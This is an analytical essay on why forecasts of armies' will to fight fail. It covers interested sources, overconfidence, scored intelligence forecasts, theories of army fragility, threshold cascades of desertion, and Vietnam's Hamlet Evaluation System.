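A forecaster can rely less on one remembered case by working out a base rate from several, including some that ended differently. Choosing the cases still takes judgement, as the dispute over North Vietnam's breaking point showed.

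### 4. Trusting interested sources

The people who know an army best, such as its commanders and trainers, usually benefit from a particular assessment of it. In The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, a former intelligence officer recalls generals repeatedly telling Congress how well the training of Iraqi and Afghan troops was going, before those troops collapsed.

But ignoring trainers would also have been a mistake, because some of the commentators most hopeful about Ukraine in 2022 were soldiers who had advised or trained its army. A source's stake shows which way its statements are likely to lean and makes statements in the other direction more credible. Joseph Dunford correctly warned senators about the Afghan forces in 2014, against the interests of his own command.

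A source can also mislead without lying. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to send troops to Siberia without American consent. Jervis explains that their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority in favour of doing so. Relying on one general from a partner force or one exile party can give an equally incomplete picture.

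Asia Business Daily's *Why US Intelligence Agencies Misjudged in the Ukraine and Afghan Wars* reports that former intelligence officials quoted by the New York Times wanted policymakers to hear from people who had worked with partner armies. Those people's views would be more useful if they came from several ranks and included a note of who gains from each answer. Institutional habits make such views harder to collect and pass on. The Cipher Brief says that American agencies do not usually analyse friendly countries and that analysts often have little contact with colleagues in the field. In 1999, CIA analysts proposed bombing targets in Belgrade without consulting officers who had lived there, and American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy.

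### 5. Mistaking misery for readiness to stop

Most Germans expected defeat long before Germany stopped fighting. Forecasters who expected misery to end the war had not considered how often countries that keep fighting are just as miserable.

Jervis gives a naval example of this mistake. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway and thought they were heading through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted an invasion of Norway equally well, and the invasion took both countries by surprise. Low morale is similarly ambiguous, because it occurs in many armies that collapse and in many that hold out.

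A calculation with invented figures shows how little such evidence may be worth. Suppose that 30% of armies in some situation collapse. Reports of low spirits come from 80% of the armies that collapse, but also from 60% of those that hold. After such a report, the chance of collapse is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.36

The report has raised the estimate only from 30% to 36%. Now suppose that whole units surrender in half of the armies that later collapse, but in only 5% of those that hold. A report of whole units surrendering raises the estimate to

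(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.81

Analysts should look for behaviour that is rare in armies that fight on, such as units surrendering together or garrisons negotiating their way out. Konrad Kellen found no whole-unit surrenders among the Viet Cong, while Afghan outposts were surrendering in groups by May 2021. Even dramatic signs need careful interpretation, since most of the French soldiers who refused to attack in 1917 stayed in their trenches.

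### 6. Pleasing superiors

Shortly before invading Ukraine, Putin humiliated Sergey Naryshkin, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, on television until he endorsed the Kremlin's line. The investigator Christo Grozev claimed that in early April 2022 Putin sacked more than 150 intelligence officers for sending over-optimistic reports about Ukraine, though War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* treats this as unconfirmed. If the claim is true, Putin punished officers for telling him what he had seemed to want to hear.

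Taipei Times reports that Ukraine's security service tracked Russian officers meeting Ukrainian officials and politicians in luxury hotels in Turkey and Egypt, and that some of those Ukrainians were informing for money. A paid informant has little reason to report that his countrymen will resist.

Democracies have milder versions of the problem. The US Defense Department paid for much of the research on Russia's army, and Cohen and O'Brien say this discouraged analysts from playing down Russian strength, though they found no deliberate dishonesty. Fear of blame also pushes analysts toward overrating an enemy, because they usually face less blame for that than for underrating one.

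Critics can be too quick to see wishful thinking, however. Jervis thought that people who seem to believe what they want often believe what they expect. He suggested that Washington misread Cuban opinion in 1961 because officials assumed that Communist governments were unpopular. As a rough test, he suggested being suspicious when beliefs with no strong logical connection support the same conclusion. For example, during the Vietnam War, most people who thought victory important also thought it possible, and most who thought defeat tolerable also thought victory impossible.

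Agencies can collect estimates before superiors state a preference, and keep dissenting views on record. Jervis also advised leaders not to let an organisation's identity or its staff's careers depend on one theory of the adversary. For example, staff in an office that exists to warn about Russian strength will find it hard to report Russian weakness.

### 7. Leaving out one's own side

An army's will to fight depends partly on what other governments do to help or hurt it. Intelligence agencies study foreigners and leave their own government's policy to others, so their forecasts tend to take that policy as given. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) counts misjudging how others will react to one's own policies as a form of misperception.

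In earlier work, Jervis described a related bias, in which a government overestimates its influence on others when they do what it wants and blames their internal motives when they do not. American views of the Afghan army followed this pattern. Generals credited its progress to American training, but after Kabul fell, President Biden said Afghan forces had been unwilling to fight for themselves. The US inspector general later put more weight on the American decision to withdraw.

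A forecast can also influence a policy it doesn't account for, as pessimism about Ukraine did. When Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, visited the Pentagon in November 2021, the Americans were convinced that Russia would invade, but they firmly refused his request for more and better weapons. He later compared his country to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but not "expensive medicines".

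The remedy is to give two conditional forecasts, such as a 40% chance that Kyiv would hold for a month with large deliveries of anti-tank missiles and a 25% chance without them. A minister needs to know that difference, which a single forecast of 30% would hide.

### 8. Overconfidence

The best direct evidence on overconfidence comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's survey of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The respondents made more than 63,000 judgements of the chances that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true.

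- When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.
- Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the know-nothing baseline of 0.25.
- 96% would have improved their scores by making every judgement less certain.

The officials did know something, since the statements they rated more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence more than cancelled out the benefit.

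Friedman also found a bias towards saying yes. He asked different groups opposite forms of some questions, and the average answers added up to 110% when they should have added up to 100%. The same bias could affect a forecast of whether a capital will fall. Asking half the analysts whether it will fall and the other half whether it will hold would show how much the wording matters.

These were quick answers to a survey, and formal estimates may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the unit was underconfident. Official review may curb snap judgements, but it seems unlikely to help a general who briefs Congress from memory or an expert speaking on television.

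Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) helps explain why experts do not learn to be less certain. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Using a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he compared hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, with foxes, who draw on many ideas. The hedgehogs were more confident and less accurate. Experts of all kinds also made excuses for their failures.

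Cohen and O'Brien apply Tetlock's list of excuses for failed forecasts to Ukraine. One excuse is "I was almost right." Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, on the first day, and Ukrainian forces delayed them long enough to spoil the plan, so some analysts argued that the capital had nearly fallen. Cohen and O'Brien doubt that a Russian column would have done well in a city full of armed defenders, and they note that Ukraine could also have had better luck. Another excuse is that the less likely outcome happened, but only an analyst who had given Kyiv a real chance of holding, such as 30%, could fairly use it.

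Feedback is the obvious remedy for overconfidence, and it can take little time. Friedman gave some officials a short account of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which they read in two minutes on average. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not see it (lower is better). Both scores are still worse than 0.25, so the officials would need more than this short account.

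### Was the problem missing information?

Some forecasters had little chance of knowing better. The Germans did not grasp how far the French mutinies had spread in 1917, and in 1941 the Soviet government gave its allies little information about its reserves. In Afghanistan, analysts expected decline but had few observers left to report the local deals that sped it up.

Ukraine fits this explanation less well. Etienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, said that France and its allies had the same information about the Russian troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. Taipei Times also reports that Polish intelligence had good insight into the Russian forces in Belarus, which were nearest Kyiv. Krawczyk described them as mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel and training. Polish intelligence concluded that they were there to distract Ukraine from a limited attack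 in the east. The same facts could have suggested that an attack on Kyiv was coming and would go badly.

Washington knew less about the Ukrainian army than about the Russian one, partly because it had not made full use of what its own trainers knew. A better count of the soldiers at Mosul was also possible. In cases like these, the information was missing because of an earlier judgement about what was worth collecting.

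Jervis's warning against hindsight applies to all eight errors. He observed that people who turned out to be wrong often had as much evidence as those who were right. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing view of Hitler, much as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view was correct. Haig was similarly hopeful about a German collapse in 1916, 1917 and 1918, and was right only once. Case histories can therefore show that a failed forecast contained an error, but not that the error caused the failure. Showing that would require many forecasts, including successful ones, and a comparison of people who made the error with people who did not. Friedman's survey offers that kind of evidence for overconfidence, but the evidence for the other seven errors comes mainly from case histories and from experiments in other settings.

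### Did policymakers ignore good estimates?

This explanation fits some of the cases. Officials set aside Alexander Leighton's reports on Japanese civilians, Haig dismissed Macdonogh's doubts about German weakness, and the CIA's sober estimates of Hanoi's will had little effect on American strategy.

Yarhi-Milo suggests this happens because leaders trust vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting people, more than abstract reports. In an interview with Debenedetti (*Q&A*, 2016), she said a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports. Vividness may also have helped Leon Gouré, who regularly briefed Robert McNamara in person on what prisoners feared. But if Brigham is right, McNamara shared the pessimists' view and escalated anyway.

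Blaming policymakers does not explain the errors about the Soviet Union in 1941, Iraq in 1991 and 2014, and Ukraine in 2022, because the estimates themselves were badly wrong. Afghanistan is a mixed case, since the agencies were more pessimistic than Biden but still expected the government to last for months. Former intelligence officers also have a stake in blaming policymakers, so their accounts need the same caution as any other interested source's.

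Volodymyr Zelensky's choices show how hard it is for a leader to know which forecasts to trust. For months he dismissed American warnings that Russia would invade, and the warnings were right. When the invasion came, he turned down American help to leave Kyiv, which Washington wrongly expected to fall. Both forecasts came from the same government within a few months, and Zelensky had no record of its past forecasts that he could have used to decide which to believe.

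## How accurate could such forecasts be?

No government appears to have published a record of its past morale forecasts, and no scholar appears to have scored a full set of them. Historians, journalists and congressional committees have mostly studied the cases that went wrong, so nobody knows what share of these forecasts were right.

### The missing scorecard

Forecasts that an enemy will go on fighting are usually correct, and few people notice them. Suppose an analyst had written on the first day of every month from January 1943 that Germany would still be fighting three months later. The first 26 forecasts would have been right, and the last three, made in March, April and May 1945, would have been wrong. The analyst would have been right 90% of the time without knowing anything about Germany, but would have missed the collapse.

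Secrecy adds to the distortion, because failures come out at hearings while accurate estimates can stay classified for decades. A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. For example, President Obama sent special forces and aircraft back to Afghanistan in 2015, which may have prevented a wider collapse.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, explain that analysts seldom use numbers and that their organisations do not routinely record how forecast events turned out. According to Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group of officials Friedman surveyed told him that feedback on their accuracy was new to them. One of his more than 250 questions, whether Iraqi forces would retake Ramadi or Mosul within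 six months, came close to a morale forecast.

### What scored intelligence forecasts show

The best evidence about intelligence forecasting in general comes from Canada. Between March 2005 and December 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government put probabilities on forecasts in internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts, using outside experts to judge what had happened.

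The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split that score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the base rate. Discrimination measures how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that do not. The analysts' discrimination removed 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's study.

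The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the best-fitting simple correction changed a stated 75% to 90%, and 90% to 100%. It cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They advised other agencies not to copy it without studying their own record.

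Later Canadian work had similar results. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". Of these, 2,013 could be scored, and they again showed good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgements were as accurate as the rest, which counts against the suspicion that the analysts did well by answering easy questions. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves.

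American results are less encouraging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* summarises two studies. Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates and found them quite overconfident at first but better over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 American forecasts on a range of subjects and found poor calibration overall, with overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes how readers turned the analysts' words into numbers, so some of the error may come from the readers, as the Canadian research would suggest.

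Trained analysts can be underconfident, which complicates the usual advice to be less certain after a failure. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that blanket instructions to beware of overconfidence may make analysts underconfident and leave decision-makers with vaguer estimates. An agency has to know whether its forecasts are overconfident or underconfident before it can correct them, and no agency has published figures that show this for morale.

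There are several reasons to doubt that analysts would forecast morale as well as the Canadians forecast other events:

- Mandel and Barnes left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgements in the reports. Forecasts about an ally's army are often conditional, because they depend on whether foreign support continues.
- They also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear. Counting these as partial or even chances raised the average score only to 0.090. But morale is particularly prone to unclear outcomes, such as an orderly retreat that one observer calls prudent and another calls a loss of will.
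- The period included the first months of the Arab uprisings, when the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell. Mandel and Barnes compared easy and hard questions, but did not report separately how the analysts did on such upheavals.

The rarity of collapse is a more basic problem. Suppose analysts make 1,000 forecasts about whether particular armies will collapse within six months, and ten of the armies collapse. If the analysts give every army a 1% chance, they are perfectly calibrated and score 0.0099, far better than the Canadians, but they have not warned of a single collapse. An average score over many quiet cases can therefore be very good even when forecasters miss the few cases that matter most. Scorers would need to report how often forecasters raised the probability before a collapse, and how often they did so for armies that held.

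### Which armies are fragile?

To do better than giving every army the same chance, a forecaster needs a feature that separates strong armies from weak ones and is visible to outsiders before the war. The political scientist Jason Lyall proposes inequality between ethnic groups. For *Divided Armies* (2020) he built a dataset called Project Mars, which covers 229 belligerents in 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, according to Our World in Data's *States involved in wars* (2026). In EGAP's *Q&A with Members*, Lyall explains that existing datasets favoured Western states and wars, so he had 134 research associates gather evidence in 21 languages. Because Project Mars includes armies that held as well as armies that broke, it avoids much of the selection problem in collections of famous failures.

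Lyall gives each ethnic group in an army a score for how the state treated it before the war: 0 for equal treatment, 0.5 for official discrimination and 1 for violent repression. He multiplies each score by the group's share of the army and adds up the results. If 60% of soldiers come from groups with equal treatment, 30% from a group facing discrimination and 10% from a repressed group, the army's inequality is

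(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.25

Soldiers from mistreated groups have less reason to fight for the state. According to a summary of the book's argument in a roundtable hosted by ISSF, an academic forum on international security, they are also more likely to desert, defect or even attack their comrades, and commanders who doubt their loyalty make choices that weaken the whole army.

Lawfare's review of the book reports that armies with extreme inequality have a 75% predicted probability of mass desertion, and the same probability of an unfavourable loss-exchange ratio (losing more soldiers than they kill). In a war between two sides, one side nearly always has the unfavourable ratio, so the baseline probability is about 50%. Raising it to 75% is a real gain for a forecaster, though still far from certainty. Mass desertion has no such obvious baseline, so its 75% figure is hard to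 interpret without the rate for more equal armies.

Lyall's dataset includes only wars with direct battle and at least 500 battle deaths, according to a book note from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo. It therefore leaves out purely guerrilla campaigns and would give little help in judging insurgents such as the Viet Cong. His measure is also limited to how armies perform in battle, and a state can survive even when its army performs terribly. Stalin's government had persecuted several of its own nationalities before 1941, and about three million of its soldiers surrendered that year, yet the Soviet Union fought on and won.

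Jasen Castillo, another political scientist, tries to explain that kind of endurance in *Endurance and War* (Stanford University Press). He thinks an army's staying power depends on how much control the regime has over its citizens and how free the armed forces are to concentrate on training for war. He told Scott, a student journalist, that a government can motivate its troops by building a professional officer corps that creates trust and loyalty, or by coercion. Castillo tested the theory on Germany in 1944–1945, France in 1940, the Soviet Union in 1941, North Vietnam from 1965 to 1973 and the United States from 1968 to 1972. The political scientist Alexander Downes, in an endorsement reproduced by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, says Castillo shows that certain non-democracies are likely to have the most cohesive armies, while democracies struggle to stay cohesive in long wars.

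Castillo used only five cases, and he knew how each had ended when he chose and classified them. A forecaster would have to classify the regime beforehand, which is much harder. In early 2003, Saddam Hussein's Iraq looked like a highly coercive state, but most of its regular soldiers went home. A defender of the theory could reply that Saddam's control was shallower than Hitler's or Stalin's, but a forecaster would have had to make that judgement before the army dissolved.

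Lyall's and Castillo's accounts can also imply opposite forecasts. A dictatorship that represses minorities should field a weaker army on Lyall's account, but its control over citizens may help it endure on Castillo's. Both can be right, since an army can suffer mass desertion in its first battles while the state can still replace the men. But a forecaster has to say which of the two effects matters for the question at hand.

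Both explanations also rely on features that change slowly. Assad's regime drew many of its senior officers from his own Alawite minority, while most of its conscripts were Sunni, and this had been true long before 2011. An analyst could reasonably have called his army fragile in any year from 2011 on, but that judgement would have given no reason to expect a collapse in late 2024 in particular.

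### Threshold cascades

Better data on armies might narrow the range of possible dates, but it probably could never narrow it to a single date. The main reason is that soldiers watch one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, analyzes decisions whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make the same choice. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before he does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, in which each new rioter lowers the risk of arrest for the next, but the reasoning also applies to desertion.

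If each of 100 soldiers has a threshold, the number of others who must desert before he does, these thresholds might run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with threshold 0 leaves first, and the soldier with threshold 1 follows. Two are now gone, so the soldier with threshold 2 leaves as well, and the process continues until all 100 have deserted.

If one soldier's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the soldier with threshold 0 still leaves, but nobody else is willing to go after seeing only one desertion, so 99 men stay. The table shows how many soldiers would be willing to leave at each point.

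| Soldiers already gone | Willing to leave, original army | Willing to leave, changed army |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

A cascade stops when the number willing to leave is no greater than the number already gone. In the changed army that happens at one. Granovetter wrote the general rule as

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the proportion who have acted by time t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. The process settles where F(r) = r.

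The average threshold is 49.5 in the original army and 49.51 in the changed one. No survey or set of interrogations could detect that difference, yet the original army dissolves and the changed one loses a single man. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer people's dispositions from what a group does. Ash Carter made this kind of inference when he judged the Iraqis at Ramadi, but men who abandon a city may differ very little from men who hold one.

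A group can also be ready to act yet do nothing, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. If all 100 people in a group have a threshold of 1, each will act after seeing one other person act, but nobody will go first. An army like that could be close to dissolving and still record no desertions.

These examples are artificially neat, so Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 groups of 100 people, all drawn from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. In a quarter of the groups nearly everyone joined, and in the rest the cascade failed. An analyst who knew the distribution of thresholds in the population, but not the thresholds in each group, could do no better than give every group a 25% chance of a successful cascade. The average Brier score would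 be 0.19, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Macy and Evtushenko found that some randomness in individual behavior made the group more predictable. Granovetter assumed that people act only when, and always when, others reach their threshold. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people sometimes act early or late, with an average error rate of about 3%. In the changed army above, one more man leaving on impulse would be enough to restart the chain. In their simulation, the groups that had previously split between success and failure now all ended with everyone joining, within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 reached that point in about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

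So the example of one altered soldier probably exaggerates how unpredictable a large army is. However, Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness made outcomes harder to predict in populations where too few people are willing to go first. A cascade should fail there, but a few chance departures can sometimes set one off. They suggest this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. An army with too few soldiers willing to go first could likewise look stable for years.

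Nobody has measured the thresholds of a real army, so these models can show what could happen but not how often it does. Real soldiers also see only part of the army, and Granovetter recognised that who is connected to whom can matter more than individual preferences. Whole garrisons can surrender at once, as in Afghanistan.

### Hidden loyalties and bluffs

The economist Timur Kuran gave reasons to expect misleading answers if forecasters try to measure thresholds by asking people. *Now Out of Never* (1991), his paper on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, distinguishes what people privately want from what they say they want, a gap he called preference falsification. Someone who dislikes the regime weighs that dislike against the penalties for showing it, which shrink as more people speak out. The public therefore looks loyal to everyone, including the dissatisfied people who help create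 that impression by hiding their views.

Kuran cited a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, that asked East Germans whether they had expected, a year earlier, such a peaceful revolution. Of those asked, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it. They knew their own grievances far better than any foreign intelligence service did, but they did not know their neighbours'. An agency with excellent sources in an army could face the same difficulty, since each officer might honestly report that the others were loyal.

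After a regime falls, its former supporters have reason to say they never supported it, and historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent. The collapse seems obvious in hindsight partly because people have changed what they are willing to admit.

Governments have reasons to mislead others about their resolve, as the political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute a territory, and state A would have a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war. If war would cost state B the equivalent of 10% of the territory, fighting is worth 30% to B (its 40% chance of winning minus the cost), so B should accept any settlement that gives it more than that. If war would cost B only 2%, it should hold out for more than 38%. Only B knows how great the cost would seem to its leaders, and in this example, the smaller it seems, the more resolute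 B is. An irresolute B therefore has a reason to claim to be resolute, since it could get a better settlement.

James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" that governments have an incentive to overstate their willingness to fight. Their adversaries know this and discount such claims, so even a government that would fight on cannot prove it by saying so. States also hide weaknesses and military plans because revealing them would help the enemy. Fearon's argument suggests that forecasters should give more weight to acts that a less determined government would be reluctant to copy. Volodymyr Zelensky's decision to stay in Kyiv was such an act, but he made it after the invasion began, too late to inform earlier forecasts.

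### Fragility and dates

These arguments strongly support James Clapper's view that will to fight is a mystery, at least when it comes to predicting when an army will break. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an interviewer that American intelligence had been "singularly unsuccessful" at predicting will to fight consistently, and that "when combat is joined, all bets are off." But his judgement of the whole record rests on his own experience, and failures are easier to remember than successes.

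Alexander Leighton's team correctly judged that Japanese civilian morale was falling, and the CIA correctly predicted in 1966 that Hanoi would not change course within nine months. But these are also selected cases, which historians remember largely because officials ignored them, so they show that good estimates are possible but not how common they are.

Ben Connable takes a position between these extremes in *From the Editor*. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will ever build a reliable general model of will to fight, because scholars disagree about human behaviour and knowledge has limits. But he compares assessing will to fight to other military intelligence, which commanders want even though it is always incomplete. Connable directs a group that offers its own tool for these assessments, so he has an interest in their being worthwhile, but his comparison is sound because an uncertain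 estimate can still be useful.

How useful such a forecast is depends on the question. In 2014, Joseph Dunford warned about the vulnerability of the Afghan forces, meaning how likely they were to break under a given strain. Forecasting when an army will break also requires knowing when the strain will come, whether allies will intervene and how soldiers will react to each other.

An analyst can have good reason to say that an army is in serious danger without being able to say when it will collapse. Suppose the analyst knows that the army has a 5% chance of collapsing each month, if it has survived until then. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%. But no single month has more than a 5% chance of being the month of collapse, and an 80% range for the date would run from about two months to almost four years.

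The forecast range narrows once a collapse has started, if forecasters revise their estimates fast enough. The August 2021 estimate that Kabul might hold for 90 days came after provincial capitals had begun to fall, when earlier estimates of the monthly risk of collapse no longer applied. By then, daily counts of surrendered garrisons would have been a better guide than any judgement of Afghan morale made that spring.

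Decision-makers also need different parts of the forecast. A minister deciding whether to arm an ally can act without a date, but an embassy planning an evacuation should care most about the earliest plausible date of collapse. If the army has a 5% risk of collapsing each month and the evacuation takes three months, there is a 14% chance that the army will collapse before everyone is out, even if the evacuation starts today.

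## Did scoring systems and computer models do better?

The 5% monthly risk in that example was an assumption. To estimate the actual risk, analysts would need measurements they could compare across months and places. Since the 1960s, officials and researchers have built several systems to provide them. These systems made judgements more consistent and left records that others could check, but they mostly measured security, military strength or violence instead of morale.

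### Grading the hamlets

The most ambitious scoring system was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American mission in South Vietnam set up in January 1967 at Robert McNamara's request. A hamlet was a settlement within a larger village. The National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* describes the system's purpose as measuring how much security the American and South Vietnamese governments maintained for the population.

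Every month the American advisor in each district graded all its hamlets. His form covered 35 topics, including Viet Cong attacks, the hamlet's defences, schools, drinking water and taxes. Grades ran from A, for the most secure hamlets, to E, and hamlets under Viet Cong control had their own category. Provincial staff reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

The US Army soon hired a company, Simulmatics, to check the grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues questioned advisors in 40 districts. Students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers used the same rules to turn these interviews into grades. The table shows how closely each set of grades correlated with the advisors' grades, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

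| Source of the comparison grades | All topics | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' reading of all the interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The advisors did best on security, and their grades had almost nothing in common with the villagers' views. Some of the disagreement came from the interviews, in which students usually spoke to only five to seven villagers per hamlet and asked about 16 of the 35 topics. The advisors' grades matched the hamlet chiefs' better, but this may overstate the advisors' accuracy, because almost half of them named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources.

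Pool and colleagues judged the system basically sound for following security trends in a district or the whole country, but not for judging one hamlet on one topic. Their evidence was weaker than this verdict suggests. In 20 of 28 districts, the advisor's average grade was within one letter of the researchers'. But about 82% of the sampled hamlets had a B or a C, so it was easy to come that close. Villagers' grades were within one letter of the advisors' in 69% of hamlets, compared with 67% expected by chance.

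The system was also weakest in the least secure areas. Of 11 advisors who thought their district had poor security, seven visited fewer than 60% of its hamlets. The student interviewers could not safely enter hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the study did not check those grades.

### When the reporter is also being judged

The officer who reviewed an advisor's grades also rated the advisor's performance, so Pool and colleagues looked for signs that advisors were inflating grades to impress their superiors. Provincial officials denied using hamlet grades in performance ratings, and only one of the 40 advisors said his superior's likely reaction affected his grades. Two said their South Vietnamese counterparts had unsuccessfully pressed them to change grades.

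The researchers concluded that advisors were not inflating their grades. But advisors who did inflate them would have had reason to deny it, and other figures in the study raise doubts. Advisors were more optimistic overall than villagers, chiefs or the researchers, and rises in the monthly averages for 16 provinces outnumbered falls by more than five to one. Security may really have been improving in 1967, though Pool and colleagues accepted that some declines might be going unreported.

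A slight reluctance to report bad news can create a large false trend. Suppose that in a district of 100 hamlets, five improve each month and five get worse. If the advisor records every improvement but only three of the declines, he will report a net gain of two hamlets a month, or 24 over a year in which nothing changed overall. Pool and colleagues argued that the advisors' optimism did not make the trends unreliable, because a constant bias affects every month equally. That argument fails if advisors are slower to record declines than improvements, or if the pressure on them grows.

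The researchers did foresee the second danger. Provincial officers often knew little about what happened in the districts, and the researchers warned that these officers might start using the scores to judge advisors as the scores became more prominent. They recommended rating advisors on candour and accuracy, and letting them change grades without justifying the change to a superior. They also suggested marking a grade with an asterisk if it had changed because the advisor had learned more, rather than because the hamlet had changed.

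Besides the pressure from formal performance ratings, senior leaders' positive statements about a campaign also affect what their subordinates report, according to War on the Rocks. An advisor who has heard his general announce progress can tell, without being told, which grades will cause him trouble.

### From grades to bombs

In 1969 the Americans introduced a revised system in which advisors no longer chose the grades. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, explain how it worked. Advisors and their staff answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grade in four steps:

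1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely.
2. It adjusted those chances after each answer, using Bayes's rule and a table showing how likely hamlets of each grade were to produce that answer.
3. It gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E. It then worked out the expected number of points and rounded it to a whole number.
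4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade.

An example with invented figures shows the second and third steps. Suppose an advisor reports a guerrilla attack, and the table puts the chance of such a report at 10% for an A hamlet, 20% for a B, 40% for a C, 60% for a D and 70% for an E. These figures add up to 200%, so dividing each by two gives the chance of each grade: 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The expected score is

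(5 × 0.05) + (4 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.30) + (1 × 0.35) = 2.2

This rounds to 2, or a D.

The new method was more consistent, because the same answers always produced the same grade. An advisor who wanted a B could no longer award one directly, though he could still slant his answers. The grade also depended on the probabilities the designers had put in the tables.

American air planners used the grades as one factor in choosing where to bomb, which let Dell and Querubin measure the effects of bombing. Because of the rounding, a hamlet that scored 4.49 on a group of questions could get a lower grade than an almost identical one that scored 4.50, making it more likely to be bombed. Comparing hamlets just above and below these thresholds comes close to a randomized experiment.

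Bombing strengthened the insurgency. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. The average chance was 38%. The same increase in bombing also reduced the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. These estimates are much better evidence than Leon Gouré's interviews, which had suggested that bombing did not drive recruitment.

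The damage then lowered the bombed hamlets' scores in the next quarter, which made further bombing more likely. The scores were helping to cause the insecurity they recorded, and planners who treated a falling score as a reason for more air strikes could not have seen this from the score alone.

Dell and Querubin could find the pattern decades later because a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM had preserved the computer tapes. Opinion surveys and military records showed similar effects, which suggests that the advisors' answers contained real information. An advisor's general impression of his district would have left no comparable data to test.

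The system still did not measure morale. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95% of the variation the items shared. A hamlet could be secure because no enemy was nearby, even if its militia had no intention of resisting one. The last ratings date from January 1974, 15 months before South Vietnam fell, so they could not have warned of the army's collapse.

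### RAND's models of will

In 2012 Ben Connable criticised efforts to assess counterinsurgency campaigns for relying too heavily on aggregated numbers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). In 2018 he and others at RAND published two models of will to fight, one for military units and one for governments. Both are structured lists of questions with no formula for a total score.

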